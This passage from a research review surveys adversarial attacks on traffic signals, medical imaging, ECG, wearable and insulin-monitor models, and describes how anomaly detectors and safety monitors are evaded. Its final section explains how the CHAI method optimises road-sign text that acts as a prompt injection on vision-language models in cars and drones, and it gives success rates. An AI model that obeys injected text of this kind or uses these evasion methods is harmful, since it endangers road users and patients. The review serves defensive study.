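The next defence is misbehaviour detection, which checks whether the content of a message is believable. I-SIG could do little of this because everything it knew about the attacker's car came from the attacker, who could invent a normal journey. *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) studies how to detect congestion attacks against I-SIG. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) covers false vehicle messages more generally and provides a simulator with 76 types of attack. This could help researchers compare detectors on the same cases, though it simulates how vehicles react and not how signals do.

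Independent sensors make it harder to fake traffic data. Chen and colleagues suggest using the vehicle detectors that many cities have already buried at the stop line. Suppose the signal controller receives reports of 12 cars queuing in a lane and gives it a green light, but the detector counts two cars and then nothing for 10 seconds. The other ten cars probably do not exist. The check comes too late to prevent the wasted green time, but the controller could ignore the same source next time. An attacker who adds only one or two cars to each queue would be harder to catch, but would also cause less delay. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) describes earlier work that combined road sensor data with social data from drivers and passengers to detect attacks on ramp meters, the signals that control entry to a motorway.

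Saleh and colleagues propose two checks that need fewer resources, but tested neither: whether the reports from different approaches are consistent, and whether a queue has grown faster than cars could have arrived. Always reporting the maximum would probably be the easiest attack to catch, because the reported queue would never shrink after a green light. An attacker who knew about the growth check could add the false cars gradually, so Saleh and colleagues want any defence tested against an adaptive attacker.

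They also suggest robust reinforcement learning, in which the controller trains with false reports to learn to choose well despite them. This may be harder for a signal than for a forecast. A forecasting model has hundreds of sensors, and the accurate 90% provide a lot of information about what the other 10% should read. The Cologne controller has one report per lane, and a false queue of ten cars can look exactly like a real one. If training taught the controller to discount long queues, it would also neglect real ones. Robust training therefore probably needs a second source of data to work well at a single junction.

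Capping the length of each green light reduces the damage even when the controller acts on false data. The signal hardware that I-SIG uses already enforces a maximum, and Chen and colleagues' attacks caused delays without exceeding it. A lower maximum would restrict the attacker further, but would also shorten the green light for real long queues.

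## Medical images

Hospitals take X-rays and scans from standard positions and with standard exposures. An attacker who can edit the stored file therefore doesn't have to allow for changes in distance, angle and light, as someone altering a road sign would. But the attacker needs access to the file, and a doctor may look at the same image as the software.

### Eyes, lungs and skin

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked models that detect three conditions: diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) in eye photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They built each model by training ResNet-50, a standard network, on public medical images. The network had already learned to recognise everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

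One attack used PGD to calculate a separate change for each image, too faint for a person to notice. The other added a single visible patch, which the team optimised over all the training images, in varying positions and rotations, so that it would work on any image. They tested each attack with full access to the model, and then by building it on a separately trained network of the same design and applying it to the model. As a control, they pasted in ordinary patches made from real images that the model had classified most confidently.

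| Images | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each model chooses between two answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0% means the attacker controlled every answer.

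The ordinary patch cut the chest X-ray model's AUC from 0.94 to 0.54. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC is a better measure than accuracy here because accuracy stayed high despite the patch, probably because most of the test images were healthy and a model could do well by answering "healthy" nearly every time.

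Researchers have also attacked segmentation models, which outline an organ or tumour instead of naming a disease. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) lists several such attacks, including one that slightly deforms the image to imitate natural variation in anatomy. A wrong outline could do harm even when the diagnosis is right, because doctors use outlines to plan radiotherapy.

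*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* found that changing one pixel could produce adversarial examples in nearly every type of medical image, though this doesn't mean such examples are common. In a lung-image test that Apostolidis and Papakostas cite, a one-pixel attack reduced accuracy by only 2% to 3%, compared with 36% for FGSM.

### Why an insider might do it

Finlayson and colleagues argue that people inside the healthcare system have a strong financial motive to carry out adversarial attacks. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 at up to $272 billion. Insurers already demand particular tests before they pay for some treatments, and Finlayson and colleagues expected them to require an algorithm's confirmation as well. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each operation could then alter pictures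 of harmless moles so that the insurer's model approves surgery. One dermatologist in Florida had recently received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

Others could have the opposite motive. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could alter a trial's scans so that tumours appear to shrink. All these cases are hypothetical.

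Anyone who can edit a scan could commit fraud more simply by changing the diagnosis code or submitting another patient's scan. But Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a substituted scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier images or searching for duplicates. An adversarial perturbation leaves the patient's own anatomy in the image. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) adds that this kind of fraud might be harder to detect than false diagnosis codes. Human review may not expose the fraud either, because a dishonest doctor could choose borderline cases on which experts disagree.

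The reply works only if the insurer relies on a model and checks whose body the image shows, but does not check whether someone has changed the file. If the insurer pays on the diagnosis code alone, submitting a false code is easier than altering an image. If the scanner stores a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, a perturbed image and a substituted one would both fail the check.

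A doctor could avoid that check by changing what the camera records. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist sticking an adversarial patch on the camera lens, and Kügler and colleagues have studied attacks in which someone draws dots and lines on skin with a pen. Neither attack requires access to a computer, but a person reviewing the picture could see the marks.

### Forged tumours

When a perturbation is invisible, a radiologist can still diagnose the scan correctly and may notice that the software has not. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) instead forged the anatomy shown in the scan to mislead radiologists as well as software.

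Their tool uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of neural networks. One generates images and the other learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to make them more realistic. The team trained one GAN to add lung cancer to a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, and another to remove it. The tool cuts a small block out of the scan and blanks the centre. One of the GANs fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue, and the tool pastes the block back.

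Researchers added cancer to 30 lung scans and removed it from another 30. They mixed these with 20 genuine scans, half of which showed cancer. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read all 80 without knowing that any had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of their readings of the scans with added tumours, and found none in 94% of their readings of the scans with tumours removed. They thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise in a single scan.

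The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them another 20 scans, half of them altered. The attack's success rate fell to 60% for added cancers (9 of 15 readings) and 87% for removed ones (13 of 15). These rates are very uncertain because the three radiologists read only five scans of each kind. The warning may have helped more with added cancers because the radiologists had a visible tumour to examine. Even after the warning, they were right only 61% of the time about whether a tumour was real or fake. They judged sites of removed tumours 30 times and recognised the removal only twice.

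Mirsky and colleagues also report higher success rates of 70% and 90% after the warning, apparently because those averages include a lung-cancer detection program. They write that the attack fooled this program completely, although in their detailed results it seems to have still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans.

To find out whether the GAN was necessary, the team pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans using a simpler automatic method. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with the GAN's near-perfect success, but the comparison is unfair because this radiologist knew to look for fakes. The GAN still did better in the second trial, which is a fairer comparison.

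A model that reports a tumour forged into a scan has classified the image correctly, so training it to resist small perturbations would not help. The hospital has to protect the file. In a penetration test at a working hospital, researchers secretly connected a device to a CT scanner's network and altered scans on their way to the archive. The archive software had more than 2,000 installations, and its supplier told the researchers that the hospitals using it did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

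Mirsky and colleagues would prefer the scanner to sign each scan digitally, so that any later change invalidates the signature. The standard file format for medical images already allows this, but they had not seen an archive use it. They also mention watermarks, hidden signals that tampering would damage, but watermarks can themselves cause errors. When Apostolidis and Papakostas added them to CT scans, the accuracy of their diagnostic models fell by almost 50%. They were looking for the most damaging positions, so a routine watermark might do less harm.

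### Can radiologists recognise fake mammograms?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a larger test with 4,346 breast X-rays from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a diagnostic model with an AUC of 0.82, and used GANs to remove cancerous tissue from positive images and add it to negative ones.

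The altered versions reversed the model's classification for 251 of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly (69.1%). Removing cancer succeeded on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), while adding it succeeded on 209 of 319 (65.5%). This difference may be due more to the model than to the forgeries, because the model already missed 40% of the real cancers and so tended to classify images as negative.

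Five breast-imaging radiologists then marked each of 436 images, half of them fake, as real, fake or unsure. Next they studied 100 real images alongside the altered versions, with the differences displayed. Finally they judged a new set of 440.

| Years in breast imaging | Fakes identified, before and after training | Real images identified, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
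| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years caught more fakes but recognised fewer real images, so overall accuracy stayed almost the same. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting fakes.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that catching more fakes would justify some extra false alarms. Whether it would depends on how rare fakes are. If 10 out of 10,000 mammograms were fake, the best-performing radiologist, who had seven years of experience, would catch about seven of them but wrongly suspect about 500 real images. Clinics could not keep investigating that many, so visual inspection seems a poor substitute for signed files.

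The two studies' percentages also measure different things. Mirsky and colleagues measured how often their attack led to a wrong diagnosis, while Zhou and colleagues asked the radiologists only whether an image was real. A radiologist might accept a fake mammogram as real and still not diagnose cancer from it. Neither study took place during routine hospital work, where a radiologist could also look at the patient's history and earlier scans.

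### What makes an attack transfer

An attacker without access to the diagnostic model has to develop an invisible perturbation using a substitute model. Bortsova and colleagues tested what makes such attacks transfer to the diagnostic model, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue.

Attacks transferred much better when the target model and the attacker's substitute were both pretrained on ImageNet than when both were trained from scratch, even if their architectures differed. This effect was larger where pretraining improved diagnosis more. The two models probably keep some of the same features from ImageNet and therefore share some weaknesses.

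Attacks built on a substitute model were considerably less successful when the target model had been trained on different data, and a different architecture reduced their success further. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, the two models had the same architecture, pretraining and training data, so the transfer results are close to the best case for an attacker without access to the target model. A hospital that trains its model on private scans may be harder to attack.

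Adversarial images made with one model can have almost no effect on a model with a very different design. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a test by Shah and colleagues in which adversarial retinal images made with one neural network reduced another's accuracy by 45%, but reduced the accuracy of a hybrid system based on detecting lesions by only 0.6%. Shah and colleagues had not designed the images to fool the hybrid system, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist a direct attack.

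Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on standard pretrained networks and public data, and to avoid disclosing design details. This could make attacks less likely to transfer between models, but withholding details conflicts with the openness expected in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues expected the architectures of most medical models to become public because peer review is so important in approving diagnostic tools.

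In pathology, the study of tissue samples, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) examined attacks on models for tissue slides in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. The field may be moving towards more shared pretraining, as developers now also build diagnostic tools on foundation models, large general-purpose models pretrained on as many as millions of slides. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* warns that subtle changes could make such a model mistake a malignant tumour for a benign one. If Bortsova and colleagues' findings also apply here, an attack on one foundation model could work against many of the tools built on it.

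### Detecting the attack, and hiding from the detector

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that attacks on medical images were easy to carry out but also easy to detect. They used the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues. PGD reduced accuracy to below 1% by changing each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255.

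By comparison, attacks on everyday photographs often needed more than eight steps, but those attacks had to produce one particular wrong label out of many, which is harder than turning a "yes" into a "no". Part of the difference may therefore come from the task rather than the images.

To detect the attacks, Ma and colleagues used the network's features, which are the values it calculates just before its final answer. A simple detector trained on these features had an AUC above 0.98 against every attack. The AUC here is the chance that the detector gives an altered image a higher suspicion score than a clean one. A detector trained on FGSM or PGD examples also detected the other attacks perfectly.

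Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explained why the altered images stood out. In a network with two possible answers, the attack pushes feature i by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) × (wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀)

where p is the probability of the answer that the attacker wants, and wᵢ₁ and wᵢ₀ are the weights that connect the feature to that answer and to the other one. The weights are fixed, so each step pushes the feature in the same direction, and eventually it reaches a value that is rare in clean images.

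Features in medical models were also easier to alter. Yao and colleagues tried to maximize the average value in one layer, with the same limit on the change to each pixel for both kinds of image. The average rose from 0.38 to 2.05 for retinal images, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for thumbnail photographs.

This flexibility also gives an attacker room to hide. Yao and colleagues worked out which features are normal for clean images with the answer they wanted, and penalised the attack for moving away from them:

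attack loss + sum over all layers of (λ/2) × d²

d is the distance from the nearest cluster of normal features, relative to the cluster's spread, and λ sets each layer's weight. Minimising the total produces an image that the model gets wrong but whose features look ordinary. In the main test, the attacker had full access to the model and changed each pixel by at most one brightness step. The five detectors below had AUCs of at least 0.99 against PGD without the penalty, but did much worse with it.

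| Detector | AUC against hidden attack, retina | AUC against hidden attack, chest |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Neural network | 0.59 | 0.34 |

An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the detector could not distinguish altered images from clean ones. An AUC near 0 means that it nearly always rates the altered image as more normal than the clean one, so the attack has made the features too typical. A defender could also flag images that look too normal. Yao and colleagues do not report trying this, and an attacker who knew about it could give the features a more ordinary amount of variation.

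Hiding an attack was harder when the attacker knew only the network's architecture. With a limit four times as large, a method similar to PGD fooled one network 83% of the time without the penalty and 68% with it. On a second network, the penalty reduced the success rate from 89% to 73%. Most detectors still performed poorly. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) also extended the attack to three-dimensional scans. The detectors in that study were trained on ordinary attacks, so training them on hidden ones might improve their results.

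Ma and colleagues also attributed the easy detection to perturbations that affected large areas outside the diseased tissue. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore limited the changes to the lesion in *LatAtk*. Their method first outlines the lesion, then disrupts the features there that matter most to a substitute model, while preserving the image's texture. They tested it on skin and retinal images and report that it succeeded more often, transferred better to other models and was better concealed than earlier attacks. An attack confined to the lesion could undermine detectors that look for changes elsewhere in the image.

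### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training needs no separate detector, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. In medicine, this means more patients are misdiagnosed even when there is no attack, which Finlayson and colleagues regard as an ethical problem.

Suppose a model reads 100,000 unaltered scans a year, and adversarial training lowers its accuracy on them from 95% to 94%. That adds 1,000 errors a year, so the training reduces total errors only if it prevents more than 1,000 successful attacks a year. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan, so developers need to know both how much accuracy falls overall and which diagnoses become less accurate.

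An insurer could accept some loss of accuracy in a model that only checks claims, in return for better resistance to fraud, provided a person reviews the claims it rejects. Doctors would go on using the more accurate model for diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues saw no general algorithmic solution in 2018 and recommended protecting the images as well.

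## Heart signals, wearables and insulin control

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time as a line. A 30-second recording with 300 samples a second is a list of 9,000 numbers, and PGD can alter them as it alters an image's pixels. But people notice changes to a line more easily than changes to a picture, and a heart monitor or insulin pump must act on its signal as it arrives.

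### Smoothing the attack

PGD changes each input value separately, so neighbouring values can move in opposite directions. In a photograph this looks like faint noise, but on an ECG it creates abrupt steps that a heart would not produce.

The usual limit ε on the size of a perturbation doesn't prevent it from making the line look jagged. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) therefore also measures smoothness, as the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation. Suppose one perturbation alternates between +1 and −1 and another rises evenly from −1 to +1, so that neither changes any value by more than 1. In the first, the differences alternate between −2 and +2, so their variance is 4 and the line looks jagged. In the second, the differences are all equal, so their variance is 0 and the line only tilts.

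Han, Hu and colleagues also made their attack smoother, in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), published in *Nature Medicine*. Their 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, gives the method:

altered recording = x + average over k of (θ smoothed by Kₖ)

Here x is the original recording and θ is a raw perturbation. Each Kₖ replaces every value of θ with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours, over a window of a different width. PGD adjusts θ and checks the result after smoothing, so it searches for a perturbation that still fools the model when smooth. Smoothing a perturbation only after it was finished could remove the details that fool the model.

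The attack targeted a neural network that sorts heart recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm linked to strokes), other rhythms and noise. The network was 88% accurate on unaltered recordings. The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly.

Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged that, on average, 98.6% still belonged to the same class. In a second test of 100 pairs, they told the altered recording from the original 95% of the time with ordinary PGD but only 62% with the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%, so Han and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they call the smoothed recordings indistinguishable from the originals.

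Three cardiologists also classified altered recordings for Chen and colleagues, and gave every one the same diagnosis as its original. They judged the rhythm by the intervals between peaks, which the attack hardly affected, and thought the small changes might be instrument noise. They did just as well on recordings altered without the smoothness measure, even though those had small false peaks. The test shows that doctors could still read the altered recordings, but it doesn't show that smoothing made the attack harder to notice.

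Both teams had full access to the model, and both edited stored recordings. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that Han's team thought a hacker would find it difficult to do the same with data from a real device.

### Attacking a live heartbeat

An attacker who alters a stored heart recording can calculate a perturbation for that specific recording. During a live measurement, the attacker must prepare the perturbation in advance, so it has to work on heartbeats that haven't happened yet. It must also work if it starts slightly early or late, and after passing through the filters that heart monitors use to remove electrical noise.

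Chen and colleagues simulated this in software. They optimised each perturbation over many possible starting times using Expectation Over Transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. They then added each one to 100 other recordings of the same class, with 200 random time shifts. The 30-second perturbations succeeded 99.64% of the time on average, but shorter ones usually worked much less well.

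In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues tried what they believe was the first physical attack on an ECG. The system they attacked classified each heartbeat separately, so they designed a perturbation shorter than one beat. It had to work on any type of beat and at any position within the beat. They also limited its height, because a tall perturbation could make the software count an extra heartbeat.

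In software, the perturbations made the classifier report one type of abnormal beat 65.4% of the time and another type 56.2% of the time. The team then attached an electrode to a healthy volunteer and added the perturbations to the signal through a wire, 40 times in each two-minute trial. On average, the classifier reported only about five extra abnormal beats of the first type and three of the second, a success rate of roughly 8% to 12%. Even without an attack, it wrongly reported the first type for about 12 of the 150 beats in each trial.

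The physical attack worked far less often than in simulation, even though the attackers knew the whole model and had wired access. An ECG specialist could also notice the perturbation. Ono and colleagues conclude that the most likely attacker is a hospital employee with access to both the device and the model.

They suggest that an attacker might want to bill for unnecessary treatment, as in the imaging scenarios, and that a patient might hide an abnormal rhythm to avoid medical costs. Han and colleagues warn of attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators that rely on ECG interpretation. All of these scenarios are hypothetical, since the experiments produced wrong labels but did not change anyone's treatment.

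### Three networks that disagree

One defence is to run several networks and ask a doctor to check any recording on which they disagree. This works poorly if they share the same weaknesses, because one attack can then fool them all in the same way. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, trained three networks to rely on different features, using two methods:

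1. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training if a linear formula can predict a network's features from those of the networks trained before it.
2. Fourier partitioning gives the first network the whole signal and each of the others a different part of its frequency range.

The system then measures disagreement:

doubt = uncertainty of the average answer − average uncertainty of the three networks

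If each of the three networks is almost certain of a different diagnosis, their average answer is very uncertain and the doubt is high. If all three are equally undecided between the same two diagnoses, the doubt is zero.

The table gives results on the public recordings that Han's team used. Both attacks used Han's smoothing, but the strong attack could change the signal five times as much as the weak one. The last column shows how often the system was either correct and confident or incorrect and uncertain, averaged over different uncertainty thresholds.

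| Three networks | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, weak attack | Accuracy, strong attack | Useful doubt, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Decorrelation and adversarial training | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 59.8% |

Combining decorrelation and partitioning barely improved accuracy under the strong attack, but made the system much better at detecting its own errors. That helps only if a doctor is available to read the doubtful recordings. Adversarial training kept far more diagnoses correct under that attack. On a second dataset, with 12 ECG channels and nine diagnoses, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings from 80% to 58%, while the combined method left it at 80%. For complex recordings, the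 combined method is therefore more practical for a hospital that rarely faces attacks.

The ordinary networks also seem to resist the weak attack better than Han's single network did. Wiedeman and Wang attribute this to the difficulty of fooling several models at once. But their attack ran for far fewer steps than Han's and divided those steps among three networks, so the results are not directly comparable.

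Wiedeman and Wang's attack was only partly adaptive. It targeted the three networks in turn, although some passages in their paper describe it as targeting only one. It was designed to make the diagnosis wrong, but not to keep the doubt score low. An attacker who knew about the doubt score would look for a perturbation that makes all three networks agree on a wrong diagnosis. Yao and colleagues got past detectors for medical images in a similar way, by adding a penalty for looking unusual. The 66.4% score is probably too optimistic, because nobody has tried this on the three networks.

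*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* limits how much a small change in the input can change the model's output. Han and colleagues suggest that models should rely more on coarse features, such as the interval between heartbeats, and the cardiologists' success supports this. They also suggest that devices should certify that nobody has altered their recordings.

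### Several vital signs at once

A model that combines many vital signs might seem harder to fool, as with sensor fusion in cars. *HealthGuard* (2019) uses this idea as a defence by learning how vital signs from different devices normally change together and looking for readings that don't fit.

Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, attacked models that combine readings from eight types of device, including monitors for blood glucose, oxygen, breathing and sleep. The models classified a patient's condition as one of 11 states, of which six were normal activities and five were linked to disease. Attacks that aimed for any wrong answer reduced accuracy by 32.27%, while those that aimed for a particular wrong answer succeeded 20.43% of the time. Combining readings may therefore make it difficult for an attacker to choose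 the false diagnosis.

The team also looked for the smallest number of devices that an attacker would have to compromise. In their example, falsifying only the oxygen reading might make a stressed patient appear to be having a heart attack. This example illustrates the attacker's goal and is not a measured result. If falsifying one reading is enough, the model is not using the others as a check.

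The eight kinds of reading came from separate public databases, so the data do not show how these signs change together in one patient. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether one false reading would conflict with the rest.

Wearable devices use motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking or falling. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers that has not yet been peer reviewed, cites a test in which an attacker with full access to an activity-recognition model used FGSM to reduce its accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4%. When attackers used a perturbation built for one sensor on another, success rates ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the type of sensor and its position on the body.

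A realistic attack on a wearable also has to produce readings that fit the physics of movement. An accelerometer and a gyroscope on the same wrist record the same motion, so a false reading from one may contradict the other. An attack could plausibly hide an elderly person's fall and delay help, but the survey found no physical tests of attacks on wearable motion sensors. In experiments with real hardware, attacks succeeded 70% to 97% of the time against systems that recognise movement by radar or Wi-Fi, but those systems read reflected radio waves, which an attacker can alter from a distance.

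### Insulin control

An artificial pancreas is a closed loop in which a sensor measures glucose, a controller chooses an insulin dose, a pump delivers it, and the dose affects later glucose readings. Some designs add a safety monitor, which checks each command and can block it before it reaches the pump. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can let it rise too high. The controller can respond to later readings, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered.

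Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked the safety monitor. Someone who can forge commands to the pump can do harm without an adversarial example, but may need one to stop the monitor from blocking those commands. In one example, tiny FGSM changes to the monitor's inputs changed its output from "unsafe" (93.39% confidence) to "safe" (99.98%).

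The team compared learned monitors with one that used 12 written rules. One rule, for instance, says that continuing to give insulin is unsafe when glucose is below 70. They also trained networks with a penalty for contradicting the rules:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × |network's verdict − rules' verdict|

The rules output 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and w sets how much they count. If the rules output 1 and the network outputs 0.2, the penalty is 0.8w. The rules guide training, but the network can still learn from examples that the rules misclassify.

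The tests used two simulated systems, with 20 patient profiles and 8,800 simulations for each. The table shows results on unaltered data. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, is high when a monitor catches most hazards and raises few false alarms.

| Monitor | F1, first system | F1, second system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
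| Network with memory | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Network with memory, trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules alone performed worst. Adding them to the simple network improved it, but adding them to the network with memory made it slightly less accurate. The network with memory was the most accurate on clean data, but it could be fragile. In the first system, random sensor noise lowered its F1 score by 36.8%, compared with 9.1% for the simple network.

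When the attacker had full access, both types of network kept higher F1 scores if they had trained with the rules. Across the tests, this training reduced robustness error, the share of verdicts that change when someone perturbs the input, by up to 54.2% on average. The claim that the rules help also depends on the F1 scores, because robustness error does not measure whether verdicts are correct, and a monitor that always answered "safe" would have an error of zero.

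Written rules have no gradient for FGSM to follow, and a small change to a reading changes their output only near a threshold. A large false reading could still make them fail: if the glucose sensor reports 150 when the true value is 60, the rule for low glucose does not trigger. Training with rules helps against small perturbations, but it can't replace an independent measurement.

These results describe the monitor's outputs. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much a missed alarm changed a simulated patient's glucose, so harm to a patient from a fooled monitor remains hypothetical. Alemzadeh's group later moved from detecting hazards to mitigating them in *KnowSafe* (2023), which also combines learned models with medical knowledge.

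### Can an explanation expose an attack?

Some medical models come with explanations, such as a list of the readings that most influenced an answer. Staff might notice an attack if the explanation made no medical sense, for instance if it showed that a heart diagnosis depended mainly on a noisy stretch between beats.

Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, examines this idea for digital twins, computer replicas of patients that update as new sensor data arrives. Imam argues that explanations help healthcare workers trust a system and help security staff find faults in it. But explanations can show attackers how a model makes decisions, and attackers can target the explanation itself. The paper reviews earlier research, proposes a design for more secure systems and simulates an attack on the explanation model. It does not include a trial with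 hospital staff, so it supports the claim that explanations help people only by argument.

The objection is serious because an explanation usually comes from the same input and model as the diagnosis. An attacker who can alter the input could look for a change that produces both a wrong diagnosis and a believable explanation for it. Staff might then trust the wrong diagnosis more than they would have without the explanation.

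Explanations can still help staff decide what to check. If an insulin recommendation depends almost entirely on one glucose reading, a nurse can check that reading with a finger-prick test, which an attacker who controls only the sensor cannot falsify. For an ECG, a doctor can look at the trace itself, which specialists in Han's and Chen's experiments could still read correctly after the attack.

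## Language models in cars and clinics

Developers are trying vision-language models in cars and drones because these models may cope with situations that are rare in the training data. Hospitals are interested in them because one model can interpret many kinds of image. The models can also process text in images, so an attacker can try to influence them by placing text where it will appear in their input.

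### How a sign becomes an instruction

A vision-language model turns an image and some text into an answer:

1. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers.
2. A tokenizer splits the operator's text, called the prompt, into short pieces (tokens) and converts these into lists of numbers of the same kind.
3. A language model processes both together and writes an answer, one token at a time.
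4. In a vehicle, ordinary software turns an answer such as "brake" into a command to the controls.

By the third step, words in the photograph and words in the prompt are in the same form. The model has learned to follow written instructions, and nothing reliably marks which ones came from the operator. A poster can therefore have the same effect as a line in the prompt, which makes this indirect prompt injection through a camera. Anyone nearby can read the text, unlike the stickers that fooled sign classifiers, which were patterns with no meaning to a person.

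A car can't ignore text, because it has to obey stop signs and the temporary signs that road workers hold up. It has to judge whether each sign has authority over it.

### Choosing the words and the colours

Holding up a sign often fails. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, give an example in which a driving model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with the word "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. They developed a method that searches for one sign that works in many pictures:

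maximise over π the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ

Here f is the model, p is its prompt and Iᵢ is one image. The function g pastes a sign into the image, π is the sign's wording and colours, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The attacker sees only the model's answers, so it has no access to gradients.

The search starts with the wording. A second language model, GPT-4, receives a description of the task and the target's prompt, and proposes short phrases. The program pastes each phrase into the training images in plain, high-contrast colours, records whether it worked and sends the result to GPT-4, which proposes another.

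Once the program has about ten phrases, it chooses among them and picks the colours at the same time. It tries random combinations, keeps those that fool the model on the most images, and draws the next batch mostly from combinations similar to those.

Wording mattered more than appearance. On a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Phrases from the list succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours, and the full method reached 72.8%.

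Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the prompt, which a manufacturer might keep secret. They call this attacker black-box, but "grey-box" would be more accurate under the NIST definitions.

### Tests on images and on a small car

The team attacked two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In DriveLM, a research driving system, each model chose an action based on street photographs. In a landing task, it chose the safer of two roofs for a drone. In CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, it had to recognise a police car. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer.

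| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |

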